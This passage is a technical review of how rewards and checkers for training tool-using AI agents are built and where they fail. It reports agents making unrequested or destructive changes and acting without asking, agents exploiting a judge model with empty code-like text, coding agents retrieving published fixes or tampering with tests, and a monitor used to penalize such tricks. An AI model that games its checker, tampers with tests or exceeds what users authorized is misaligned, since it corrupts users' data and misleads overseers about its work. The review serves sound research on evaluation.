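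*RSPO* (2026) has clearer evidence that a partial reward can mislead. A 1.5B model was trained on WebShop, a simulated online shop, using only a dense reward. That reward rose throughout training, but the success rate rose at first and then fell. The paper's method uses dense rewards to help the model explore, but always finishes with the outcome reward.

### What would reconcile the findings

Most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how often the model succeeds before training. The airline models began at around 60%. At that rate, even four attempts include both successes and failures 84% of the time, so few groups of attempts needed step rewards to provide a signal. In *T1*, full successes were too rare to learn from, so partial credit was the only available signal. Model size matters mainly because it affects this starting success rate. A larger model, or a smaller one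 fine-tuned on worked examples, can succeed often enough to learn from the final-state reward.

A final-state reward gives less signal on longer tasks, however. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can't undo mistakes, it completes 13% of 40-step tasks, 5% of 60-step tasks and 0.6% of 100-step tasks. For an 80% chance of at least one success, it would need about 12, 35 and 270 attempts respectively. Real agents often recover from errors, so their success rates fall more slowly, but each attempt at a long task also uses more compute. CANOPY's approach of making more attempts therefore works for AppWorld, where its attempts averaged about 11,000 tokens, but the compute required grows quickly for tasks that run for hundreds of steps.

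With a limited budget, the evidence favours using partial credit only where the outcome gives no signal, as *Lean4AgenticRL* does, and basing it on checks of the state where possible. The fraction of checks passed reaches its maximum only when the task is done, so a model that keeps improving its score must eventually finish the task. If lookups earn points, a model can keep raising its score without finishing. No published experiment has yet varied the reward and the number of attempts together while holding total compute equal, which would be needed to determine how much partial credit helps.

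## The case for also checking what else the agent changed

If an agent moves Dana's review to 4 pm but also deletes Omar's, a check of Dana's event still passes. On a stricter view, the agent got only half the job right, because it made the requested change but broke the frame condition, which is the requirement that nothing else change.

The name comes from a problem that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. When they wrote down the effects of actions in formal logic, they found that they also had to state what each action left unchanged. To prove that one person could phone another, they had to assume that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number in the telephone book. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues discussed a similar gap in rewards. A robot rewarded for carrying a box across a room has no reason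 to avoid a vase in its path, so it may knock the vase over if that is quicker. They called such results negative side effects.

The condition is easier to enforce in a database than in a room, because a program can list every record before and after the agent works. The whole-database comparisons in τ-bench and WorkBench enforce it, but only for tasks with a single right outcome. Three benchmarks from 2026, Agent-Diff, SABench and CAREFUL-Bench, instead identify the individual changes or calls that the task did not require. All three evaluate existing models, so they measure how often agents do too much, but not what happens when developers train on such a check.

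### Agent-Diff: every change needs an explanation

Pysklo and colleagues give agents replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Each run starts from a fresh copy, and a program saves all the tables before and after the run. Comparing the two versions produces a state diff with three lists. A record is listed as added if its identifier appears only in the later version, deleted if it appears only in the earlier one, and changed if it appears in both with different contents.

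The author of a task writes assertions about these lists. Each assertion gives a type of change, a table, conditions on the record's fields, and the number of records that should match. The calendar task needs only one:

```json
{
  "diff_type": "updated",
  "entity": "events",
  "where": {"id": "evt_17", "start": "2026-12-10T16:00"},
  "expected_count": 1
}
```

A closed-world rule covers everything else. An assertion must explain every change, unless the change affects only fields that the author has chosen to ignore, such as the time of the last update. Let "clean" be 1 if an attempt obeys this rule and 0 if it doesn't, and let sat(a) be 1 if assertion a holds and 0 otherwise. For a task with a set of assertions A,

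$$\text{pass} = \text{clean} \times \prod_{a \in A} \text{sat}(a), \qquad \text{score} = \text{clean} \times \sum_{a \in A} \text{sat}(a)$$

An agent that satisfies five of six assertions scores 5, but it scores 0 if it also renamed an unrelated file.

Under this rule, the author doesn't have to foresee mistakes. The duplicate review fails even without a separate test like the one in the AppWorld example, because no assertion accounts for the new event.

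### SABench: subtracting what the user authorized

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced SABench, which examines the agent's calls as well as the data they leave behind. Its tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the developers list the writes (calls that change data) that the user has authorized. A program then extracts the agent's successful writes and reduces each one to its tool, its action, the record it affected, the fields it changed, and whether it reached anyone outside the organization. If W is the set of these writes, the unauthorized ones are

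$$W \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}})$$

The paper defines collateral damage as any change outside two allowed sets, A_explicit and A_implicit. The developers list the changes in A_explicit, while A_implicit allows only marking an email as read when the agent has also replied to it, forwarded it or otherwise dealt with it. A separate test replays the writes and checks whether they achieved the user's goal.

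In one task, the user asks the agent to reply to a client's complaint about a software timeout. Four of the eleven models tested sent the reply and then added a comment to a linked internal ticket. They achieved the goal, but the comment counts as unauthorized because the user asked only for a reply.

### The calendar task under both checks

Suppose Agent-Diff uses the assertion above, and SABench's authorization set allows the agent to change the start time of `evt_17` and notify Dana. The two methods then judge four attempts as follows:

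| Attempt | State diff | Agent-Diff | Unauthorized writes | SABench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference call | `evt_17` changed | pass | none | goal met, no violation |
| Reference call plus duplicate | `evt_17` changed, one event added | fail | creating the event | goal met, violation |
| Omar's review moved, then moved back, then the reference call | `evt_17` changed | pass | changing `evt_18` | goal met, violation |
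| No call | no changes | fail | none | goal not met, no violation |

They disagree about the agent that moved Omar's review by mistake and then put it back. The calendar ends up right, but Omar may have received two confusing messages. Agent-Diff would not detect those messages, because Pysklo and colleagues treat notifications as irrelevant to evaluation and leave them out of their replicas.

SABench's stricter approach shares a weakness with reference calls, because the task's author has to list every acceptable action, though not every order in which the agent might perform them. If the authorization set lists only `update_event`, an agent that uses `shift_event` to make the same change commits a violation. Failed calls don't count, so an agent can try a wrong name, get an error and correct it without penalty.

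### Why extra calls cost nothing on BFCL

BFCL's multi-turn tests have four categories of 200 conversations each, set in eight simulated services such as a file system and a trading account. In *CAREFUL-BENCH*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) examined the code of BFCL's checker. After each user turn, the checker runs the reference calls on a second copy of the services and compares it with the agent's copy. The turn passes if both copies have the same public data and every result from the reference calls also appears among the agent's results.

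The number of calls doesn't affect the result, so an agent can delete a file and recreate it, or read the same inbox four times, and still pass. The checker also skips any data that a service stores as private, such as the file system's current folder.

To score the extra calls, Kovalenko and Redchych first had to find out what each of the 128 functions does, since the documentation doesn't describe their effects. They ran every function in BFCL's own simulators from a range of starting states and compared the data before and after. They classed the 49 functions that changed something as writes and the other 79 as reads. They then repeated each write with the same arguments and found that 16 can change the data again, as when an agent sends the same message twice. Human and AI annotators classified writes as destructive if they delete or overwrite data, reach other people, move money or act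 in the physical world, which gave a final list of 24.

CAREFUL-Bench uses these labels to rescore logged conversations. A conversation passes if BFCL's checker accepts it, the agent made no destructive calls beyond those in the reference, and it didn't needlessly repeat a write that has a further effect each time. The table shows results for the base category, in percent.

| Model | BFCL's checker | CAREFUL-Bench |
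|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0 | 62.5 |
| xLAM-2-3B | 72.5 | 68.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5 | 69.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0 | 46.5 |

The leading open model dropped from 77.0% to 62.5% and fell behind Claude Sonnet 5.5, which lost only 2.5 points. Llama-xLAM-2-8B made 48 destructive calls beyond those in the reference, while Sonnet made 17. The gap was wider when BFCL removed a function that the task needed. Models tended to substitute a destructive function for the missing one, so Llama-xLAM-2-8B made 104 such calls and its score fell from 72% to 50%. However, the ranking among the 11 open models hardly changed.

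These drops reflect destructive calls that left no visible difference in the simulator, not lasting damage to other records. Every conversation that lost credit had already passed BFCL's checker, so the public data was right at the end of each turn. Some of the destructive calls would matter in real software, where deleting and recreating a file can lose its history. Others may be acceptable alternatives. For example, if the reference copies a file and then deletes the original, an agent that moves the file instead breaks the rule, because moving counts as destructive and isn't in the reference. The published rule also makes no exception for failed calls, so an agent that retries a failed deletion may lose credit for the conversation.

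Kovalenko and Redchych also tested whether models behave better when the function descriptions label each function as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat. For the eight models tested, average BFCL accuracy changed by at most 1.9 points, which is within the variation between runs. Unrequested destructive calls fell slightly for three models and rose for five. The prompts didn't tell the models to use the labels, so an explicit instruction might still help.

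### How often agents exceed a request

SABench tests this more directly, with 11 models and 201 tasks. The models achieved the user's goal in 89.2% of the 2,211 runs and made at least one unauthorized write in 15.2%. Of the runs that achieved the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized write.

That last figure overstates how often agents spoil a finished job. In 45 tasks the request is ambiguous. For example, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when Alice has sent two with that subject. The agent should ask which one, so the authorization set is empty and any write is a violation. The list of goals is also empty, so the run counts as successful whatever the agent does. These tasks account for 192 of the 252 "successful" runs with a violation. In the other 156 tasks, 60 of the 1,477 successful runs included an unauthorized write, or 4.1%, with a 95% interval of 2.2% to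 6.4%.

Acting without asking on the ambiguous tasks was still a fault, because the system prompt told the models to ask when a request was unclear. They acted without asking in 38.8% of these runs. Compared with records that stood alone, violations were also about twice as common for records that were part of a series or thread, or had related records in another tool.

A model's success rate gives little indication of how careful it is. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 achieved almost the same share of goals (87.6% and 88.1%), but DeepSeek made unauthorized writes in 23.9% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

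### Asking before a destructive call

An obvious remedy is to make the agent ask first. SABench's developers tested this on 115 tasks, including all 45 ambiguous ones, by telling three models to stop and ask before contacting anyone outside the organization or changing a record the user hadn't named. The published goal rates fell by 13 to 17 points, but those rates include the ambiguous tasks, whose goals always count as achieved. Removing them gives the last two columns of this table:

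| Model | Runs with unauthorized writes, before | With the rule | Goals achieved on the 70 clear tasks, before | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% | 5.2% | 93% | 66% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2% | 12.2% | 90% | 67% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3% | 7.0% | 96% | 74% |

The rule prevented at least half of the violations, but the models then failed many tasks they could have completed. Some of these failures occur because SABench has no simulated user to answer questions, so asking one ends the run. A real user could say yes, and the agent would lose only a turn.

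BFCL has the same problem, but worse, because its user messages are fixed in advance. In the base category, 322 of the 734 reference turns include a destructive call, and an agent that asks for permission first fails the turn. CAREFUL-Bench adds a scripted user who can answer. This raised Claude Haiku 5.5's average score from 49.1% to 53.5%, mainly because it could get answers to clarifying questions. The models almost never asked for permission. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive call, no model completed more than 6 with every such call confirmed.

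### Right results reached the wrong way

An agent can also leave the data exactly as it should be without having good reason to act. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks for a refund of a duplicate charge. The agent refunds the right charge and the right amount, but never checks that the charge was a duplicate. The paper's benchmark, SafeActBench, records each fact the agent has established and where it came from. Reading the amount of one charge doesn't establish the amount of another, even if both are $49.99.

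They tested five models, each with two kinds of agent software. The agents were right 78% to 98% of the time when they were shown a proposed action and asked whether to allow, block or defer it. They succeeded in only 31% to 61% of cases when they had to gather the evidence themselves and then take exactly one action. The failures also include cases where the agent took the wrong action or none, so the figures don't show how often a correct result lacked evidence.

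*PolicyGuide* (2026) counts those cases on customer-service tasks with written policies. In runs that passed the outcome check, an ordinary agent made 25.4% of its changes to airline records and 47.6% of its changes to retail records without first doing a lookup that the policy required. The paper's method, which guides the agent through the required steps, reduced these shares to 15.6% and 34.7%.

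In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for a wider range of faults in τ-bench. They call a run a corrupt success if it reaches the right result but breaks a rule, misinforms the customer, ignores a stated preference or leaves a question unanswered. The table shows success rates before and after they excluded these runs.

| Model | Retail, all successes | Retail, corrupt ones excluded | Airline, all successes | Airline, corrupt ones excluded |
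|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the field. GPT-5 judged all the runs, including its own. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that it flagged and agreed with about 94% of its verdicts, but this check could not reveal faults that GPT-5 missed. Forbidden or unauthorized actions made up only 24% to 35% of the violations in these runs. The others included promises that the agent never carried out, as well as false statements about policy and invented flight details, which a more careful comparison of databases would not catch.

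Some violations matter very little. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned full reward on τ²-bench. But across all the Claude runs in the study, 449 of 723 violations consisted of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. The rules forbid this, but a customer would hardly notice it.

Final-state checks also catch many policy violations. According to *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), some τ-bench tools carry out any well-formed change, even one the policy forbids. But in 78% of the airline failures the paper studied, the final database was wrong, so comparing it with the goal state would reveal the failure.

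Final-state rewards can also train an agent to check whether a charge is really a duplicate, without anyone scoring the lookup itself. This requires training tasks with enough charges that only look like duplicates, so that an agent that never checks will refund some of them by mistake and lose reward. It doesn't work for rules whose violation never affects the data.

### Who decides what the agent may change

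For all these checks, someone has to decide what a request permits. In one SABench task, the agent has to move a review with external partners to 11 am, and notifying them of the change without being asked counts as a violation. In the calendar example, the mistake was not notifying Dana. Either choice is defensible, but an agent trained on one would lose reward under the other.

SABench's developers asked three people outside the project to judge 106 possible writes without seeing the official labels. The annotators reached a clear majority on only 78 writes, and the majority agreed with the label on 72 of those. In all six disagreements, the majority accepted a write that SABench labels as forbidden. The annotators were too divided or unsure to reach a clear majority on the other 28. SABench seems to be stricter than most people, and about a quarter of these writes may have no agreed answer.

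The overall violation rate also depends on the policy:

| What counts as unauthorized | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| Any write outside the authorization set | 15.2% |
| The same, but with more bookkeeping allowed | 15.2% |
| Only writes to records the agent had no permission to change | 13.3% |
| Only writes visible outside the organization | 7.6% |

Making the check allow more bookkeeping changes makes almost no difference, which weakens the objection that it mostly penalizes trivial changes. In the clear tasks where the user had authorized some change, 70% of the flagged writes affected a record other than the one the user had authorized the agent to change. Still, a thoughtful human assistant might well have added the comment to the complaint's ticket, and a strict reward would teach an agent not to do so.

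The annotators for CAREFUL-Bench, two Claude models and the paper's two authors, disagreed in a similar way. They were unanimous on 38 of the 49 writes. On three functions, both humans disagreed with both models. The humans thought that removing an empty folder was destructive but that overwriting a file or filing a support ticket was not. Kovalenko and Redchych resolved such cases by treating a function as destructive if any annotator did. Claude Haiku 5.5's count of unrequested destructive calls ranges from 70 to 201 depending on whose list the scorer uses, but the models' ranking barely changes. Evaluators can report several versions of the score, but anyone using it as a training reward has to choose one.

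### Training on the stricter check

Some developers have already trained agents with a frame condition as part of the reward. MUA-RL used τ-bench's comparison of the whole database. AppWorld's tests also look for unintended changes, so the outcome reward in *Explore More, Drift Less* probably did too, though Abrich's audit of AppWorld and WorkArena found gaps. Neither study trained a second model without the frame condition, so its contribution is unknown.

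Both rewards give zero to idle and harmful attempts alike. A developer could separate them by giving −1 for an unrequested change, but GRPO's arithmetic shows a risk. Suppose that one attempt succeeds, one does nothing and two change the wrong record. The next table compares the rewards, and also covers a group in which nobody succeeds:

| Attempts | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| One success, one idle, two harmful, no penalty | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
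| The same, with a penalty | 1, 0, −1, −1 | +1.51, +0.30, −0.90, −0.90 |
| One idle, three harmful, with a penalty | 0, −1, −1, −1 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

With the penalty, training reinforces doing nothing, most strongly when every other attempt does harm. A model that rarely succeeds could learn to stop acting before it learns to act correctly. Garg and colleagues proposed a change to GRPO that keeps the baseline at or above the lowest correct score. This change would give the idle attempt a negative advantage in both groups.

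The closest experiment on training used worked examples instead of reinforcement learning. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, built a simulated office called EffectWorld. An agent fails a task there if it changes anything outside the task's goal, makes a destructive call without the user's confirmation, repeats a write that shouldn't be repeated, or changes a record without reading it first. Before training, Qwen3-4B made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 tasks and changed unrelated records in 10% of tasks. Fine-tuning on correct examples raised its success rate from 53% to 99% and removed the violations.

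The caution didn't carry over well to new tools. The table shows results on 547 tasks in an online shop whose tools weren't part of the model's training.

| Training | Success rate | Unconfirmed destructive calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 7 |
| Correct examples | 82.6% | 24 |
| Correct examples, with effects described and some tools renamed | 83.9% | 19 |
| Correct examples, then more of the same | 83.7% | 24 |
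| Correct examples, then pairs of good and bad actions | 67.1% | 5 |

Fine-tuning made the model better at shopping but less likely to ask before paying, cancelling or refunding. Kovalenko and Redchych think the model had learned to associate asking with the names of the office tools. Describing each tool's effects led to an improvement too small to distinguish from chance.

The last row comes from direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model to prefer one response over another. It produced the fewest unconfirmed calls, but success was 16.6 points lower than for the model that had only continued training on correct examples. The bad actions covered 18 kinds of mistake, and only three involved unsafe changes to data, so the experiment doesn't show whether learning caution caused the lower success.

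## How programs that check the final state go wrong

Every reward for correct effects depends on a checker, which can pass a wrong run (a false positive) or fail a right one (a false negative). Either error can mislead training, as the call matcher's errors did in the payment example.

Random errors in a checker do limited harm. If it passes 90% of right runs and 20% of wrong ones, right runs still get far more reward on average, and over many updates the model moves towards them. But a checker is usually a fixed program, so it tends to make the same mistakes every time. A test that doesn't count messages will miss every extra message, so its false positive rate for that mistake is 100%. Abrich cites work finding that a model can still learn the right behaviour despite random noise, but that systematic false positives can make training stall or collapse.

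### Planting errors in correct runs

Abrich's audit of AppWorld and WorkArena looked for systematic errors with mutation testing, a method from software engineering. Programmers plant faults in a program to find out whether its tests catch them. Here the benchmark's reference solution took the place of the program, and the checker took the place of the tests. The audit had four steps:

1. Reset the software and run the reference solution with one edit, which leaves something out, writes a wrong value or adds a change that nobody requested.
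2. Read the stored data separately from the checker, to find out what the edit did.
3. Call the benchmark's own checker, unmodified.
4. Count a pass as a false positive only if the separate reading confirms the wrong effect.

The separate reading is necessary because some edits are harmless. For example, an agent that likes the same song twice still leaves only one like. Abrich also gave each checker correct runs of nearly identical tasks, such as the same payment with a different amount.

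| Planted error | AppWorld, rejected | AppWorld, false positives | WorkArena, rejected | WorkArena, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | 168 of 168 | 0 | 84 of 93 | 0 |
| Unrequested change | 9 of 48 | 6 | 0 of 36 | 36 |
| Run of a nearly identical task | 43 of 43 | 0 | 75 of 75 | 0 |

The other passes were the nine harmless omissions in WorkArena and 33 AppWorld runs in which the repeated call wrote nothing further. All 42 confirmed errors were unrequested additions rather than omissions or wrong values.

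### The work dinner

One of the accepted duplicates came from the work-dinner task, where the agent has to request payment from three coworkers. Abrich's edit repeated the last call, so one coworker received two requests and two notifications. Both this run and the correct one passed the task's four tests.

The tests for unrequested changes miss the duplicate because it goes into a table that was supposed to change and leaves the older requests alone. The test of the new requests misses it too, because it stores them in a dictionary, a structure with one entry per name. With invented names and amounts, the problem looks like this:

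```python
expected = {"ana": 24.00, "ben": 31.50, "chloe": 24.00}
requests = [("ana", 24.00), ("ben", 31.50),
            ("chloe", 24.00), ("chloe", 24.00)]

dict(requests) == expected       # True: the duplicate disappears
len(requests) == len(expected)   # False: four requests, not three
```

A template about adding songs to a Spotify queue had the same gap. Its test compares sets of song identifiers, and a set keeps only one copy of each item, so this test also misses duplicates. AppWorld builds three tasks from every template, and the duplicate passed in all six tasks built from these two templates. Repeating the last call added data in five of the 16 templates that Abrich audited, and the tests for the other three of those five rejected the duplicate.

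The last line of the example fixes this problem. Abrich added one count assertion to a copy of each template's tests. The new copies rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs, as well as the 13 older agent runs on these templates that had passed the original tests. One of those 13 had filled the queue but also started playing music, which nobody had asked for, and both versions of the tests accepted it. AppWorld's guide for task authors already recommends counting new records.

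### A warning that disappears with the page

WorkArena tests for unrequested changes, but the evidence can be lost before the checker reads it. The test applies to tasks in which an agent fills in a form in ServiceNow, which companies use to track incidents and requests. The checker compares the fields named in the task with the saved record. For other fields, it relies on a script in the web page that sets a flag if the agent changes one. Submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag.

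Abrich paired runs that filled in one extra field with runs that filled in only the requested fields. When the checker ran once, after submission, it passed both runs in all 36 complete pairs. Another 48 planned pairs produced no usable result because WorkArena had generated conflicting serial numbers or the extra field was hidden or locked.

BrowserGym, the software that runs WorkArena, normally calls the checker after every step, so Abrich tested that too, on 12 extra fields:

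| Extra field | Filled in first | Filled in last |
|---|---|---|
| Drop-down list (4 fields) | caught | caught |
| Text or link to another record (8 fields) | caught | full reward |

According to Abrich, a browser reports a change to a drop-down list as soon as someone picks an option, but reports a change to a text field only when the user moves on to something else. If the agent fills in the text field last, it then clicks "submit", and the page disappears a moment later. A repaired checker that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

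Abrich picked all these edits by hand, so the counts don't give an error rate for either benchmark. The audit tried only one unrequested change in AppWorld, repeating the last call, and it covered eight of the 30 templates in the training set.

Agents sometimes repeat payment requests unprompted. AppWorld's developers published runs by 2024 models, and 249 of them create a payment request. In 29 of these, the agent sent the same request call twice, and in six of those the database ended up with two identical requests. All 29 runs failed, some on a test that counted requests, so the tests never wrongly passed a run with a repeated call.

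### What training does with a blind spot

The dinner tasks belong to AppWorld's training set. *Explore More, Drift Less* and *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* both report training on 90 tasks, the size of that set, and both compute their rewards from the test results alone. A duplicate request would therefore have earned full reward.

Suppose two of four attempts send the three requests correctly, one sends a duplicate and one sends nothing. With the original tests, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. GRPO then gives the attempt with the duplicate the same advantage as the correct attempts, +0.58, and gives the idle attempt −1.73. With the count assertion, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the attempt with the duplicate gets an advantage of −1.00.

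The original reward makes attempts that send a duplicate more likely, but it does the same for correct attempts. If a model sends a duplicate in one of every three successful attempts, the reward neither raises nor lowers that rate. The rate may still drift by chance, or because of what the model learns from other tasks. Abrich proposes measuring this by training one model on the original tests and another on the repaired ones with equal compute, but nobody has run the experiment.

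This kind of gap is also hard to find from the rewards. A common way to look for exploits is to add an exploit to a run and see whether the score goes up, but the duplicate doesn't change the score.

### Passing by doing nothing

A blind spot in the check does more damage when the wrong behaviour is easier than the right one, and doing nothing is the easiest behaviour of all. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that returned empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, higher than the 35% they cite for an agent built on GPT-4o. The empty-response agent scored 6% on the retail tasks.

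These points come from requests that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The right final state is the starting state, so the database comparison judges the data correctly, but it can't establish whether the agent looked up the ticket, understood the rule and declined, or did nothing. Zhu and colleagues found a second shortcut in a few tasks graded by searching the agent's reply for text from the database. An agent could pass those tasks by printing the whole database.

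A weak model in training could raise its score to 38% by learning to give up on every request. That would have at least doubled the starting scores of the three Qwen3 models that Zhao and colleagues trained on these tasks. The models evidently didn't learn to do this, although the smallest finished below 38%.

τ-bench has since had a clean-up. According to Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, earlier researchers identified dozens of invalid tasks, and a revised version called τ-bench Verified corrected them. Keren and colleagues call a task valid if a program can check the result and if the goal state is consistent with the instructions and reachable. A refusal task meets both conditions, so correcting invalid tasks would not by itself stop an idle agent from passing. τ-bench can also check particular actions and messages, but Keren and colleagues note that most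 tasks leave those checks out of the main reward.

The problem now matters little for the highest-scoring models. Gemini 3 Flash scores between 82% and 94% on the three domains of τ², which it could not do without completing most of the tasks that require a change. (On harder tasks that Keren and colleagues generated for the same domains, it scored between 28% and 61%.) Anyone training a small model on refusal tasks still needs evidence that the agent refused, such as a required lookup or a message to the customer.

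### Good runs that fail

State checks accept any route to the right data, which was the main argument for them, but they still reject some good work. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 published runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models judged every run from its screenshots and actions. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those the models disagreed on.

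| Benchmark | Failures audited | Good runs rejected | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

23 of the 150 verdicts were wrong (15.3%, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%). OSWorld is the most relevant to state checks because it tests the final state of a virtual computer. Its checkers rejected eight runs that had solved the task in a way the author hadn't foreseen. One of its broken tasks required the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery. WebArena's errors came mostly from matching the text of answers, and AssistantBench's from websites that had changed or blocked the agent.

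WorkArena rejected no good run in this sample. In Abrich's audit, it passed every run with an extra field when called after submission, so its form checker seems to err on the lenient side. But the sample has only 24 runs, so the true share of wrong rejections could still be above 10%. Dong and colleagues also did not audit passes, so their figures don't show which kind of error is more common.

State checks can also break over time. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld had stopped working because the websites had changed since the benchmark's release. This lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points.

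In training, a task that no attempt can pass gives every attempt zero, so it wastes compute but doesn't teach the model anything false. A checker that accepts one valid solution and rejects another does more harm, because GRPO then pushes the model away from the rejected one. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), which covers rewards for coding agents, reports that badly made tasks were much more common among those a model never solved. Some had instructions of only a few words, and others had tests for something the instructions didn't mention. The team built an agent to read each task and its tests and filter out bad tasks. Training on the remaining tasks gave better results on two of three coding benchmarks and about the same on the third.

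The filter also makes mistakes. F1 is a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and the filter's best version scored 81 out of 100 on it when judging whether the tests matched the instructions. The same version did better at judging whether the instructions were clear, scoring about 91.

### When a model learns to fool the checker

A run with the duplicate payment earns no more reward than a correct run, so training doesn't favor it. Other gaps in the check let a model earn reward for a task it can't do, and models often learn to exploit these during reinforcement learning.

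In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) ran into a problem with their checker while training an agent in a simulated phone. The checker compares each change the agent makes with a reference action instead of comparing final states. This is partly so that it can distinguish an agent that adds an event in the wrong place and then corrects it from one that gets it right the first time. Identifiers must match exactly. A language model judges whether free text, such as the body of an email, is equivalent to the reference.

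In search tasks, the only change to check is the agent's final message to the user. During training, the agent learned to fill that message with increasingly complicated code-like text that contained no answer, and the judge model accepted it. Froger and colleagues added a second check that needed no knowledge of the task and covered the message's style, and the exploit stopped.

The Gaia2 checker agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 runs, and 99% of the runs it passed were correct. For a language model that judged the whole run on its own, the figures were 72% and 53%. But those runs came from models solving tasks in the ordinary way. Training against the checker changes the runs it receives, so it may not be as accurate after a thousand updates.

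### Weak and strong checkers compared

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how this accuracy changes during training. Their models answered medical and scientific questions without tools, and a language model scored each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with two checkers. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger models on about 76% to 83% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%.

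Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the checker had newly begun to credit. Let N be 1 for a newly credited criterion, J be 1 if all three panel models reject it, and w be its weight. The exploitation rate is

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

or the weighted share of new credit that the whole panel considers undeserved.

| Checker used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
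|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak checker, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. On HealthBench, an outside medical test, the model trained with the weak checker peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong checker was still improving at the end. The medical experiment showed the same rise in undeserved credit with 14B and 32B models, so the effect wasn't limited to a small model.

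The weak checker gave about seven times as much undeserved credit as the strong one, but the two made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. Both accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or were merely on the right topic. A program that compares database fields can't make mistakes like these, so the percentages don't apply to state checks.

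The study also found that, with the strong checker, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model covered more of the listed points but was less accurate and less concise, which the rubrics hardly penalised. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a better checker can't make up for a missing criterion. The dinner test had the same problem, since it applied its conditions correctly but none of them covered the number of requests.

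### Coding agents that look up the answer

Rewards for coding agents usually come from tests of the final files, which are also state checks. *The Verification Horizon* describes models that passed such tests by finding the published fix for a bug instead of working it out. The Qwen Team had already removed later changes from each project's history and cut network access where tasks didn't need it. Even so, attempts that retrieved solution material passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. Attempts that tampered with the tests passed only 47% of the time.

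The team then added a monitor that reads the full record of each attempt, looks for a list of suspicious patterns and reduces the reward where it finds them. Another agent reviewed new attempts at intervals and added any new tricks to the list. These are the averages over three versions of SWE-bench:

| Result | No monitor in training | Monitor in training |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a suspicious action | 40.2% | 60.5% |
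| Passed with a suspicious action | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The last row is the sum of the other two and shows the score from the tests alone. The monitored model scored almost 8 points lower, so a developer choosing by test results would have picked the other model, even though the monitored one solved far more problems honestly.

The weakness is that the same monitor determined the penalty in training and defined an honest pass. If the model had learned a trick that the monitor doesn't detect, passes that used it would appear as honest in the table. The regular reviews and the size of the change make this less likely.

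### Repairs and what they cost

A count assertion takes one line of code, but someone has to notice that it is missing, and it would not catch the agent that also started the music. Abrich suggests comparing the whole final state with the expected one in every task. This would catch both mistakes but, as in WorkBench, works best when a task has only one right outcome.

Mutation tests find such gaps before training without calling a language model. They require software that resets cleanly, a reference solution that passes, and new code for every benchmark. They can also be slow. A WorkArena run took about 71 seconds, and the server allowed only one at a time. Grading every run with every checker would have taken about 60 hours, so Abrich tested only about a sixth of the combinations.

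The independent reading of the data makes the results believable, but it can also go wrong. In AppWorld, it counted writes without comparing their values. An earlier version of the WorkArena audit included nine false positives because Abrich's own code had overwritten the serial number that the checker expected. Abrich later found the fault by rereading the code and withdrew the nine results.

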